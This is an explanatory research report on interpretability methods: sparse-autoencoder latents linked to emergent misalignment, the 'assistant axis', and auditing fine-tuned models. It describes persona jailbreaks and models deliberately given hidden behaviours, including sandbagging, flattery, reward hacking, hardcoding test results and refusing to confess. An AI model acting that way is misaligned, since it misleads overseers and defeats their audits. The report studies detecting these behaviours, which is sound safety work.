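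## Assistant-persona latents that weaken under fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues searched only among the latents that became more active when fine-tuning made GPT-4o malicious. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the latents that became less active. Many of the most influential ones relate to answering questions and giving advice, which is much of what the model had learned in post-training.

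Assistant-persona latents are a hard test for a dictionary trained on a base model, because a base model hasn't yet learned to be an assistant. Wang and colleagues trained the dictionary discussed here, which also contains the toxic-persona latent, on GPT-4o's base model and pre-training text. It therefore learned nothing from the chat model, and it learned from conversations only if the pre-training text included some.

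### Restoring good behaviour

OpenAI numbered the latents from the bottom of the ranking, so #-1 lost the most activation. It then steered the misaligned models towards each of the bottom 1,000, at the same strength as in the first round of the earlier search. The ten latents that reduced misalignment most were:

| Latent | Where it fires most strongly in web text |
|---|---|
| #-1, explanatory content | instructions and explanations for consumers |
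| #-66, sad news | notices of grief and remorse |
| #-348, answer in Q&A (a) | the label that introduces an answer |
| #-278, answer in Q&A (b) | new lines and the start of an answer |
| #-75, quotes in official announcements | quotations in news and official statements |
| #-505, directive advice | strategic recommendations |
| #-135, planning advice | risk assessments and evidence-based recommendations |
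| #-950, lifestyle advice | personal views on learning and self-improvement |
| #-860, supportive peer advice | sympathetic anecdotes with tips |
| #-249, formal documentation | legal, financial and regulatory language |

Seven of the ten involve answers, explanations or advice. Two of them ranked below 850th, so others may well fall beyond the cut-off at 1,000.

Latent #-1 had the strongest effect. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. The other nine also reduced misalignment, but each made answers less coherent.

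Steering in the opposite direction was less effective. When OpenAI subtracted these latents from the original GPT-4o, many had only a limited ability to make it misaligned. The misaligned-persona latents, by contrast, could make a model either more or less misaligned. OpenAI concludes that those latents drive misalignment and that the assistant latents protect against it.

### From explanatory prose to the start of a reply

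GPT-5 labeled #-1 "explanatory content" after reading the web passages on which the latent fires most strongly. In conversations, it fires most strongly on the last token of the marker that opens an assistant message, where it is the most active latent in the dictionary. It is also slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system message, on "you" in the user's message and on many tokens of the reply.

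So a base dictionary can capture something important at a template token, even though its training text probably contained few or no such tokens. But it may not capture what the model has computed about the request at that token.

The dictionary includes latent #-1, but its label can still mislead. "Explanatory content" correctly describes the web passages, yet an auditor who saw it weaken after fine-tuning might think the model had merely become less likely to explain things. OpenAI calls #-1 the "assistant persona" latent instead.

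The old label may be more accurate than that name suggests. A chat model usually answers in clear, explanatory prose, so a latent that represents "an explanation comes next" would also fire at the start of most replies. Steering towards #-1 gave answers that GPT-5 described as "clear, neutral, practical advice", and steering away gave "creative, abstract, and whimsical" ones. Both results are as consistent with a latent for a writing style as with one for a character.

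The activity on "ChatGPT" and "you" favours the assistant reading, because those words don't introduce an explanation. OpenAI also had the model answer the same questions once as an assistant and once as a user. Latent #-1 ranked ninth by how much more active it was in the assistant's answers. That links it to the role, but its rank suggests it is probably only one part of how the dictionary represents the assistant.

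A further test would be to ask the assistant for a poem or a single word. If #-1 stayed strong at the start of the reply, it would be tracking the speaker more than the style. Running base GPT-4o on the same transcripts would show whether the latent fired there before post-training. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the latent always fired at the start of such replies, which would make the old label too narrow, or whether post-training made it fire there.

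### The same pattern in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for weakened latents in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another on good answers about the same subject. They then ranked the latents much as Wang and colleagues had, but compared each misaligned copy with its aligned counterpart instead of the original model. This mostly cancels changes that come from the subject alone, which helps because even fine-tuning on good medical advice had strengthened misalignment latents in the earlier Llama experiment.

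Fine-tuning on the harmful answers made 17–35% of replies misaligned, depending on the model and subject, while fine-tuning on the good answers never produced more than 0.42%. Vetter and colleagues then used the latents' labels to sort the 200 with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases. Most had no evident link to alignment and either detected particular tokens or related to the structure of the prompt or conversation.

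Among the remaining latents, those for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became weaker. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers.

The team steered the misaligned models towards some of the weakened latents. The table gives results for the models fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

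| Model | Latent | Misaligned answers before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | assistant role-claims | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | safety consent warning | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | polite uncertainty markers | 27.5% | 1.3% |

These effects mostly carried over to the other subjects, although the models fine-tuned on security advice were harder to repair. Unlike latent #-1 in GPT-4o, the latents did not make the misaligned models more coherent.

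Some of the large group of apparently irrelevant latents may be relevant after all. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 latents per model for steering by reading their labels, and they acknowledge that this can miss latents whose labels don't sound relevant. This method might have missed GPT-4o's #-1, since a label based on its strongest activations in chats could easily describe it as a marker of conversation structure. OpenAI avoided this problem by steering with all 1,000 candidates before interpreting the best ones.

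Labels seem to help find latents that cause misalignment. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the 200 that had shifted most. At their best coherent settings, the random latents produced misaligned answers 0.06–0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the latents chosen by label. The team didn't make the same comparison for latents that restore good behaviour, so some of the latents it set aside may also restore it.

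### Which dictionaries these results rest on

The open-model results say much less about base dictionaries than the GPT-4o result does:

| Model studied | Source of the dictionary | Latents | Model that supplied the activations | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2.1 million | base | pre-training documents |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* | 131,000 | chat | about 70% the Pile, 30% conversations |
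| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 131,000 | not specified | not specified |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma Scope 2 | 262,000 | not specified | not specified |

The "assistant role-claims" latent in the Llama dictionary is unsurprising and doesn't show that a base dictionary would contain one. For the Gemma models, Vetter and colleagues name the release but not which of its dictionaries they used, and both releases include dictionaries for base and chat models. Only the GPT-4o evidence therefore supports the claim that a base dictionary contains an assistant latent.

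### Tracing latents to web text

Vetter and colleagues also studied what kind of web text activates the latents that cause misalignment. For each of 23 such latents, they ranked a million documents from an open pre-training corpus by the latent's average activation. They used this corpus as a stand-in because the developers of the four models haven't published their own training data. The top documents often involved fictional villains, domination or coercive control, while the sarcasm latents fired on mocking prose about many different subjects.

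Fine-tuning a model on a latent's top 1,000 documents made that latent more active in 21 of the 23 cases, but this didn't reliably make the model misaligned. Having GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by such documents worked better. The results for Gemma 3 27B, using 1,000 examples and the same learning rate each time, were:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
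|---|---|---|
| Human-written text that activates the latent, cleaned up | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Human-written text chosen at random, cleaned up | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| New answers based on text that activates the latent | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New answers based on random text | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The team suggests that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pre-training to the assistant role, and that training on a villain's story does this less well than training on an assistant's villainous answers. The loss of assistant latents in GPT-4o could be part of the same change, with the new persona replacing the usual one. But the written answers differ from the web text in both phrasing and format, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

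The team didn't trace the weakened latents in this way. Tracing them would show whether a latent for the assistant's identity responds to doctors, teachers and advice columnists in web text, or mainly to text about AI systems.

### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, addressed this question with a direction that they found without a dictionary. They had three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions as themselves and then in 275 other roles, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost. They averaged the activations over each set of replies and subtracted:

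axis = mean(x as the default assistant) − mean(x when fully playing another role)

The axis is a difference in means, computed the same way as the refusal direction but with roles in place of harmful and harmless requests. It also closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. The assistant is therefore near one end of that direction, close to reviewers and consultants and far from bards and tricksters.

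Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to invent a human biography or a new name, and strong steering often made them write mystical, poetic prose. Steering towards it made them give fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a malicious persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time.

The contrast between practical advice and whimsy resembles the effect of steering with GPT-4o's #-1. The axis may also explain why removing assistant latents did so little harm there. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but prompting for the demon led to more harmful answers. Moving away from the assistant lets other characters take over but doesn't determine whether they are malicious.

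### What the axis stands for in a base model

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis exists before post-training by running base Gemma 2 27B on the replies the chat version had written in each role. They then recomputed the main directions along which the roles differ. The first three had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those from the chat model, and the default assistant was again at one end of the first direction. The base model therefore already distinguishes these roles in much the same way when it reads their replies.

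The team also reports a similarity above 0.99 between the two models' average activations for each role. This is less informative because averages over long replies probably share a large component regardless of role. Both models read identical text, so the test can't show whether the base model would adopt such a character when generating its own text.

In a second experiment, the team took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each combination of opening and steering strength.

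When the direction was added, the speakers more often had supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less often had a religious purpose. They also more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

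The base models' later layers clearly respond to the direction, so it already has some meaning before post-training. The evidence that it represents *human* helpers is weaker. An opening such as "My job is to" suggests a human speaker with an occupation, so the test is biased towards therapists over software. Openings that suit a machine equally well, such as the first line of a manual, would be a fairer test.

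Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are similar directions for single traits, such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes how to extract them automatically from a written description of a trait. A language model writes prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, and the vector is the difference in means between the two groups. Lu and colleagues, summarising the work of Chen and colleagues, write that the vectors can detect character changes caused by fine-tuning and help prevent them during training.

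These vectors can also be found without a dictionary, but finding one in a chat model doesn't show that its base model has the same direction. The extraction requires a model to follow instructions about how to behave, which base models do poorly. Researchers could get around this as Lu and colleagues did, by running the base model on the chat model's replies.

### Weakening without fine-tuning

The conversation alone can lower a model's position along the assistant axis, even if training hasn't changed the model. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near their usual position while helping with code or writing, but moved away from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in position. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore needs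 to use the same conversations.

The team also tried to hold the assistant in place by setting a minimum along the axis, a method it calls activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum allowed component along the axis. If τ is 3, the formula adds 2v to an activation whose component is 1 and leaves one whose component is 5 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping activations at several layers reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on ability tests. The method might also work on misaligned fine-tunes, for which OpenAI suggests restoring assistant latents, but these experiments tested it on jailbreaks and long conversations instead.

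### How much of the assistant is in the base model

The GPT-4o latent and the assistant axis suggest that post-training built the assistant partly from helpful ways of speaking already present in the base model. A base dictionary can therefore include part of the assistant under a label such as "explanatory content" or "supportive peer advice". It may be less able to represent the part about being an AI. Using a crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found chat-specific latents for questions about the model's own experience, but this method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one used in a new way.

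Researchers could test how much of the assistant persona a base dictionary captures in Gemma 2 27B, which has both an assistant axis and Gemma Scope dictionaries. They could rebuild the axis from the base dictionary's latents, as Galichin and colleagues did with the refusal direction, and then steer the chat model separately with the rebuilt part and the remainder. If the rebuilt part made the model helpful and the remainder made it describe itself as an AI, the base dictionary would be missing something specific to the assistant. If the rebuilt part did both, the dictionary would already contain the assistant character, and the main task would be to relabel its latents using conversations.

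## Auditing a fine-tuned model with a reused dictionary

An auditor usually knows less than the researchers in the persona studies did. The auditor has a fine-tuned chat model and only a dictionary from an earlier version of it, and doesn't know what behaviour the fine-tuning added, if any. Wang and colleagues could rank latents by their effect on a known misbehaviour, but an auditor has to use the latents to form a first guess at what the behaviour is. Researchers test whether auditors can do this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an investigator who doesn't know about it to find it.

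### Tests with an inherited dictionary

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closest to the auditor's situation in *AuditBench*. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or arguing against AI regulation. They taught each behaviour either through example conversations or through synthetic documents describing a model that has it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in one of two ways, which gave 56 models.

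The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. When the investigator could only chat with the model, 35.5% of runs succeeded. In another condition, it could also see latents from a dictionary that the company Goodfire had released for the original Llama chat model. To select these latents, the team ran 50 fixed prompts through the fine-tuned model, took the 50 most active latents at each token, and removed those that concerned syntax or had no common theme.

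The dictionary helped little on any type of model. The best tool, which didn't use activations, had a helper model write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0%.

The dictionary had one clear success. On a model that had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the dictionary and 8 of 16 with it. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But two tools that needed no dictionary succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The dictionary showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

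These results may understate what an inherited dictionary can do. The tool listed the most active latents in the fine-tuned model without subtracting their activity in the original. Many latents are probably strong in any conversation with an assistant, so they would keep weaker ones that fine-tuning had changed off the list. Wang and colleagues instead ranked latents by how much their activity changed. On the other hand, the test was easier than it would be for a base dictionary, because this dictionary came from the chat model, which is closer to the fine-tuned one.

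*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar attempt on two models that had learned to underperform deliberately on ability tests. The auditing team did not use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers tried Goodfire's dictionary on the two models, already knowing that both were underperforming deliberately. Some of the most active latents looked suspicious, but the researchers thought false alarms were still possible, and they were divided on whether the dictionary would have helped. The auditing team also had no access to the original models, so it could not have compared latents before and after fine-tuning.

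Human teams did better in a 2025 game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in which the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the reward used to train it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The teams also had other tools, so this result doesn't show how much a dictionary helped. It would support reuse only if the decisive clue came from a dictionary trained before the researchers planted the objective.

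### Reading activation differences without a dictionary

An auditor who has both models can also compare their activations directly. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference:

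δ = mean(x_fine-tuned − x_original)

To translate δ into words, they then inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token and recorded the tokens it predicted. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments", even though the web text had nothing to do with finance. Adding δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

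An investigator based on GPT-5 received the averaged activation differences and could ask the models five questions. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best investigator without the differences succeeded for only 39%, even with 50 questions. With the differences, the investigator did less well on details, giving a nearly complete description in 30% of cases. Still, a dictionary is only worth using if it reveals something this simple average doesn't.

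The same study also gives a reason to distrust tests on planted behaviours. The team thinks the traces are a form of overfitting, because every fine-tuning example shares a subject and the model can lower its loss by representing that subject constantly. Replacing the fine-tuned activation along δ with the original one worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, improved predictions on ordinary text.

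Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, even at a ratio of one to ten. With equal amounts, the investigators no longer averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A method that easily finds planted behaviours, whether or not it uses a dictionary, may therefore do much worse on a model trained on many things at once.

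### Reserving latents for what changed

Ordinary crosscoders do badly on narrow fine-tunes because shared latents reduce the training loss more than latents for a small change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models. They also add a term to the loss that only these reserved latents can reduce:

difference loss = ‖(x_fine-tuned − x_original) − Σ f_j (d_j,fine-tuned − d_j,original)‖²

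The sum covers only the reserved latents. As before, f_j is a latent's firing strength and the two d_j are its directions in the two models. In the toy model, suppose fine-tuning changes the activation on a poison request from (0, 3, 0) to (0.6, 3, 2.4). The difference is (0.6, 0, 2.4), so the chemistry component cancels. This term stays at 6.12 until a reserved latent represents the change, however well a shared latent reconstructs chemistry.

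The training text also matters. Besides web pages and conversations, it included 200,000 prompts, half with replies from the original model and half with replies from the fine-tuned one. The team ran both models on both kinds of reply, so a planted behaviour can appear in the text even if the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

The team tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. Some had been trained on false facts or bad advice, one hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For each model, they examined the three reserved latents whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the original. They counted a success if a latent was linked to the planted behaviour both by steering with it and by the text that activated it most strongly.

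Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier variant, DSF, which designates some latents as shared but has no difference loss, succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on the setting and which of the paper's counts one uses.

The researchers knew what they had planted when they judged the latents, so "ten out of ten" means that a relevant latent was there to find. In a separate test, closer to an audit, a language model that didn't know the subject saw five passages that activated a latent and two steered replies, and guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning. For misalignment and false facts, its guesses received grades comparable to the best ones obtained with activation differences, but its grades were lower for the love of cats.

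Kassem and colleagues report a "false positive" rate of 0% for their method and 40% for DSF, but these are miss rates, because they count the models on which a method found nothing. They tested for actual false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. No latent stood out, which is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass when the models are identical. An auditor compares models that differ in many harmless ways, so a model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a better control.

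By default, Delta-Crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have, but results were similar in the two settings where that data was left out. The method requires training a new dictionary on about 200 million tokens from both models instead of reusing an existing one, so it is an option for when the inherited dictionary fails.

### What a frozen dictionary measures

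If an auditor runs the same unchanged dictionary on both models and the latents differ, fine-tuning may have changed what the model represents, or it may have moved the activations to where the dictionary describes them badly. Chopra assumes the former, arguing that because the dictionary is frozen, any change in its latents reflects "a genuine representational shift". But a frozen dictionary can still fit the fine-tuned model's activations less well, and that could also change the latents.

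Chopra's main evidence is that the latent activations changed far more than the activations themselves, whose cosine similarity never fell below 0.960. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.960 still differ by about 28% of their length, since the squared difference is 2 × (1 − 0.960) = 0.08 of the squared length.

A large component common to all tokens can also keep the raw cosine high. Suppose an activation changes from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 0, 1), where the 3 is the same for every token. The cosine is 0.9, even though everything specific to the token has changed. A dictionary with offset (3, 0, 0) and one latent for each of the other coordinates captures this change correctly, because its latent activations go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

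In other cases the change in the latents may be unimportant, because a small shift can switch off latents that were just above their thresholds.

Comparing reconstruction errors before and after fine-tuning would help separate these explanations, but Chopra doesn't report the error on the fine-tuned models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), a study of image models, reports that the original dictionary left at most 25% of the variance unexplained in two fine-tuned versions. That limits the total misfit, but working out how much fine-tuning added requires subtracting the original model's error.

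Chopra's latents diverged most at layer 22, the latest layer tested, which is also consistent with misfit. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) finds that fixed dictionaries become less reliable as models train on their own output, and that they degrade most in later layers.

Chopra's experiment also shows how hard it can be to guess the purpose of fine-tuning from a list of latents. The experiment nudged the original activations along the main directions of change and recorded which latents switched on or off most often. For the model trained on refusals, only 2 of the 30 listed latents at layer 7 had labels related to safety, and none of the 10 at layer 22 did. For the model trained on logical relations between sentences, 4 of the 10 latents at layer 22 were about code.

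Chopra takes the unrelated latents as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs more than it needs to, but they could also be latents that switch easily under any shift. A good control would use the difference between the activations at two randomly chosen tokens. *Narrow Finetuning* used such differences in a different test and found that they disturb a model more than purely random directions do, which makes them a stricter comparison.

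### Why a hit counts for more than a miss

A suspicious latent can be informative even if the dictionary is poor overall. If it fires more after fine-tuning, and steering with it changes the model's behaviour in a matching way, the auditor has learned something that doesn't depend on the other latents. Both findings are necessary. Steering with the toxic-persona latent makes even the original GPT-4o malicious, so a steering effect alone doesn't show that fine-tuning introduced the behaviour.

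An audit that finds nothing suspicious doesn't show that the model is harmless. The dictionary may have missed a harmful behaviour, spread it across several features or mislabelled it, or the prompts may never have triggered it. One *AuditBench* model gave uniformly positive feedback only when the user was a researcher at Anthropic, and neither the dictionary nor any other activation-based tool helped to find this behaviour.

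A made-up example shows how unequal the evidence can be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a planted behaviour. The audit finds it in half of those 200, as in the best *AuditBench* case for the dictionary, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 800.

| Result of the audit | Models with a planted behaviour | Models without one | Probability of a planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something found | 100 | 40 | 71% |
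| Nothing found | 100 | 760 | 12% |

Before the audit, the probability that the model had the behaviour was 20%. Finding the behaviour raises it to 71%, while finding nothing lowers it only to 12%. If the audit found 90% of planted behaviours, finding nothing would lower it to less than 3%. The weight of a null result therefore depends on the evidence that the method would detect a behaviour if it were present, and most of that evidence comes from narrow fine-tunes that are unusually easy to interpret.

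### A sequence of checks

The experiments suggest an order in which to use an inherited dictionary, starting with checks on whether its latents are worth reading. The order itself is an inference. The evidence for the individual checks varies:

| Check | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error by token type | Tested with dictionaries trained on chat models; inferred for base dictionaries |
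| Share of the mean activation shift that the reconstruction loses | Inferred from a similar test on the refusal direction |
| Latents that fall as well as latents that rise | Tested on GPT-4o with a base dictionary |
| Labels re-read on chat text | Used on GPT-4o, but with no measurement of the benefit |
| Steering | Tested on several models |
| Further training or a new dictionary | Tested for reconstruction; mixed results for individual latents |

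The auditor would start by running both models on the same conversations and measuring the dictionary's reconstruction error separately on the user's message, the template tokens before the reply, and the reply. If the error is large just before the reply, the auditor can't conclude anything from inactive refusal or persona latents there. If the error is much larger in the fine-tuned model than in the original, some of the changes in the latents are probably due to the dictionary fitting the fine-tuned model poorly.

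The next check asks whether the dictionary captures the change between the models. Let Δ be the difference between their mean activations on the same text, and Δ̂ the same difference computed from the reconstructions:

Δ = mean(x_fine-tuned) − mean(x_original)

Δ̂ = mean(x̂_fine-tuned) − mean(x̂_original)

share lost = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

A value of 0 means the reconstruction preserves the whole shift, and 1 means it does no better than showing no shift. The value can exceed 1 if the reconstruction moves in the wrong direction. Kissane and colleagues used the same measure for refusal in Qwen 1.5, except that they compared two sets of prompts instead of two models.

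In the toy model, suppose fine-tuning moves every activation from (0.6, 3, 0) to (1.2, 3, 0.8). Then Δ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), with a squared length of 1. The dictionary that has only "formal" and "chemistry" gives Δ̂ = (0.6, 0, 0), so it loses 0.8², or 0.64, of the squared length of Δ. Its error on the fine-tuned activation is only 5.8% of that activation's squared length (0.64 out of 11.08), which looks harmless. The auditor would see "formal" double in strength and might conclude that the model now writes more formally, but would miss the move towards refusal.

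The toy dictionary with a rejection-letter latent does better on this check. With two active latents, it reconstructs the two activations as (0.3, 3, 0.4) and (0.9, 3, 1.2). Both reconstructions have the same error, which cancels when we subtract them, so Δ̂ equals Δ. Constant errors don't affect this check, so it adds information to the ordinary reconstruction score.

An average shift can hide a rare behaviour. If the behaviour appears on one prompt in 100, Δ contains only 1% of its effect, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for different groups of prompts and for each template position. The auditor can also study what the dictionary misses, Δ − Δ̂, by translating it into words and steering with it, as *Narrow Finetuning* did with the whole difference. Applying those methods to the missed part is this report's inference, but it would need no new dictionary.

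If the dictionary preserves most of the shift, the auditor can rank the latents by how much they rise or fall. An auditor who looked only at rises would have missed the assistant latents that weakened in GPT-4o. The comparison may also detect a weak effect before behaviour changes, since the toxic-persona latent rose when only 5% of the training data was bad. A second model fine-tuned on similar but harmless data would be a useful control, like the ones Vetter and colleagues used.

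*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a baseline that averages a model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and then passes the average through a frozen dictionary. This takes little compute, but it can miss latents that fire on only a few prompts. For example, if a latent with a threshold of 1 has a score of 10 on five prompts and 0 on the other 110, its average score is 0.43, so it appears inactive. Running the dictionary on each prompt and then averaging the latent activations avoids this problem.

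The auditor then needs to read chat passages on which the highest-ranked latents fire, including passages from the fine-tuned model. A label from web text is a reasonable starting point, but the strongest assistant latent in GPT-4o was one labeled "explanatory content". Filtering by label before reading the passages risks removing the latents whose role has changed.

The auditor can steer by adding a latent's direction to the original model and subtracting it from the fine-tuned one. Kassem and colleagues used open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and "Tell me a story", which don't require a guess about the behaviour. Their method made one model talk about a vote on abortion, though the prompt didn't mention the subject. It worked less well at revealing a love of cats, which showed up clearly only when they asked about favourite animals. An auditor may therefore need to steer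 first with general prompts to form a guess, then with specific ones to test it. Steering with random latents at the same strength shows how much of the effect any disturbance would cause.

### Retraining the dictionary

If the dictionary loses much of the shift or reconstructs the important tokens badly, the remaining option is to train it further on the fine-tuned model or train a new one. In Mistral, 5 million tokens were enough to repair most of the reconstruction on web text. The training text should include conversations, because including them mattered a lot for refusal in Qwen 1.5.

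However, a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better latents. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, training the dictionary further largely restored its reconstruction. But in the Pythia models, information relevant to the test tasks became less concentrated in individual latents, though the full set still contained it. In the Gemma models, the effect on latents depended on the layer and the measure. An auditor who reads latents one at a time could find the repaired dictionary harder to use.

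*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a larger mismatch between reconstruction and task performance. SAEs adapted to fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error on average than the base-model SAEs, and used fewer latents. But the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting AI-written text.

Two dictionaries can also have similar scores but contain different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Even the 5-million-token SAE came fairly close to the 500-million-token one in how well its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions. The team then paired each latent with a counterpart in the 500-million-token dictionary, once by detector and once by direction. For a strict match, both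 pairings had to give the same counterpart, and both cosine similarities had to exceed 0.7.

| Training tokens, Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK: same counterpart in both pairings | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

A match between two latents is often weak evidence that they represent the same concept. In one moderately similar pair, the small dictionary's latent fired on medical words, especially about cancer, while its counterpart fired on mathematical expressions and code. With 50 million tokens, fewer than a third of the BatchTopK latents had a strict match.

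More data can't fully solve the problem, because Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on identical data learned substantially different latents when they started from different random weights. In two of their own three example pairs, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights, so new dictionaries with different starting weights might match even less. A latent without a match may still be useful, since the smaller dictionaries sometimes isolated known concepts better than the large one. But auditors can't assume that an old latent's label and steering results apply to its counterpart in a new dictionary.

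Continuing to train the old dictionary should change its latents less than training from scratch, though Kissane and colleagues didn't measure this in their repair. An auditor can compare each latent's detector and direction before and after the extra training, then repeat the labelling and steering for those that changed. If an important finding comes from a new dictionary, it is also worth training a second one from different random weights. If both contain a latent that responds to the same text and has the same effect when steered, the finding is less likely to be an accident of one training run.
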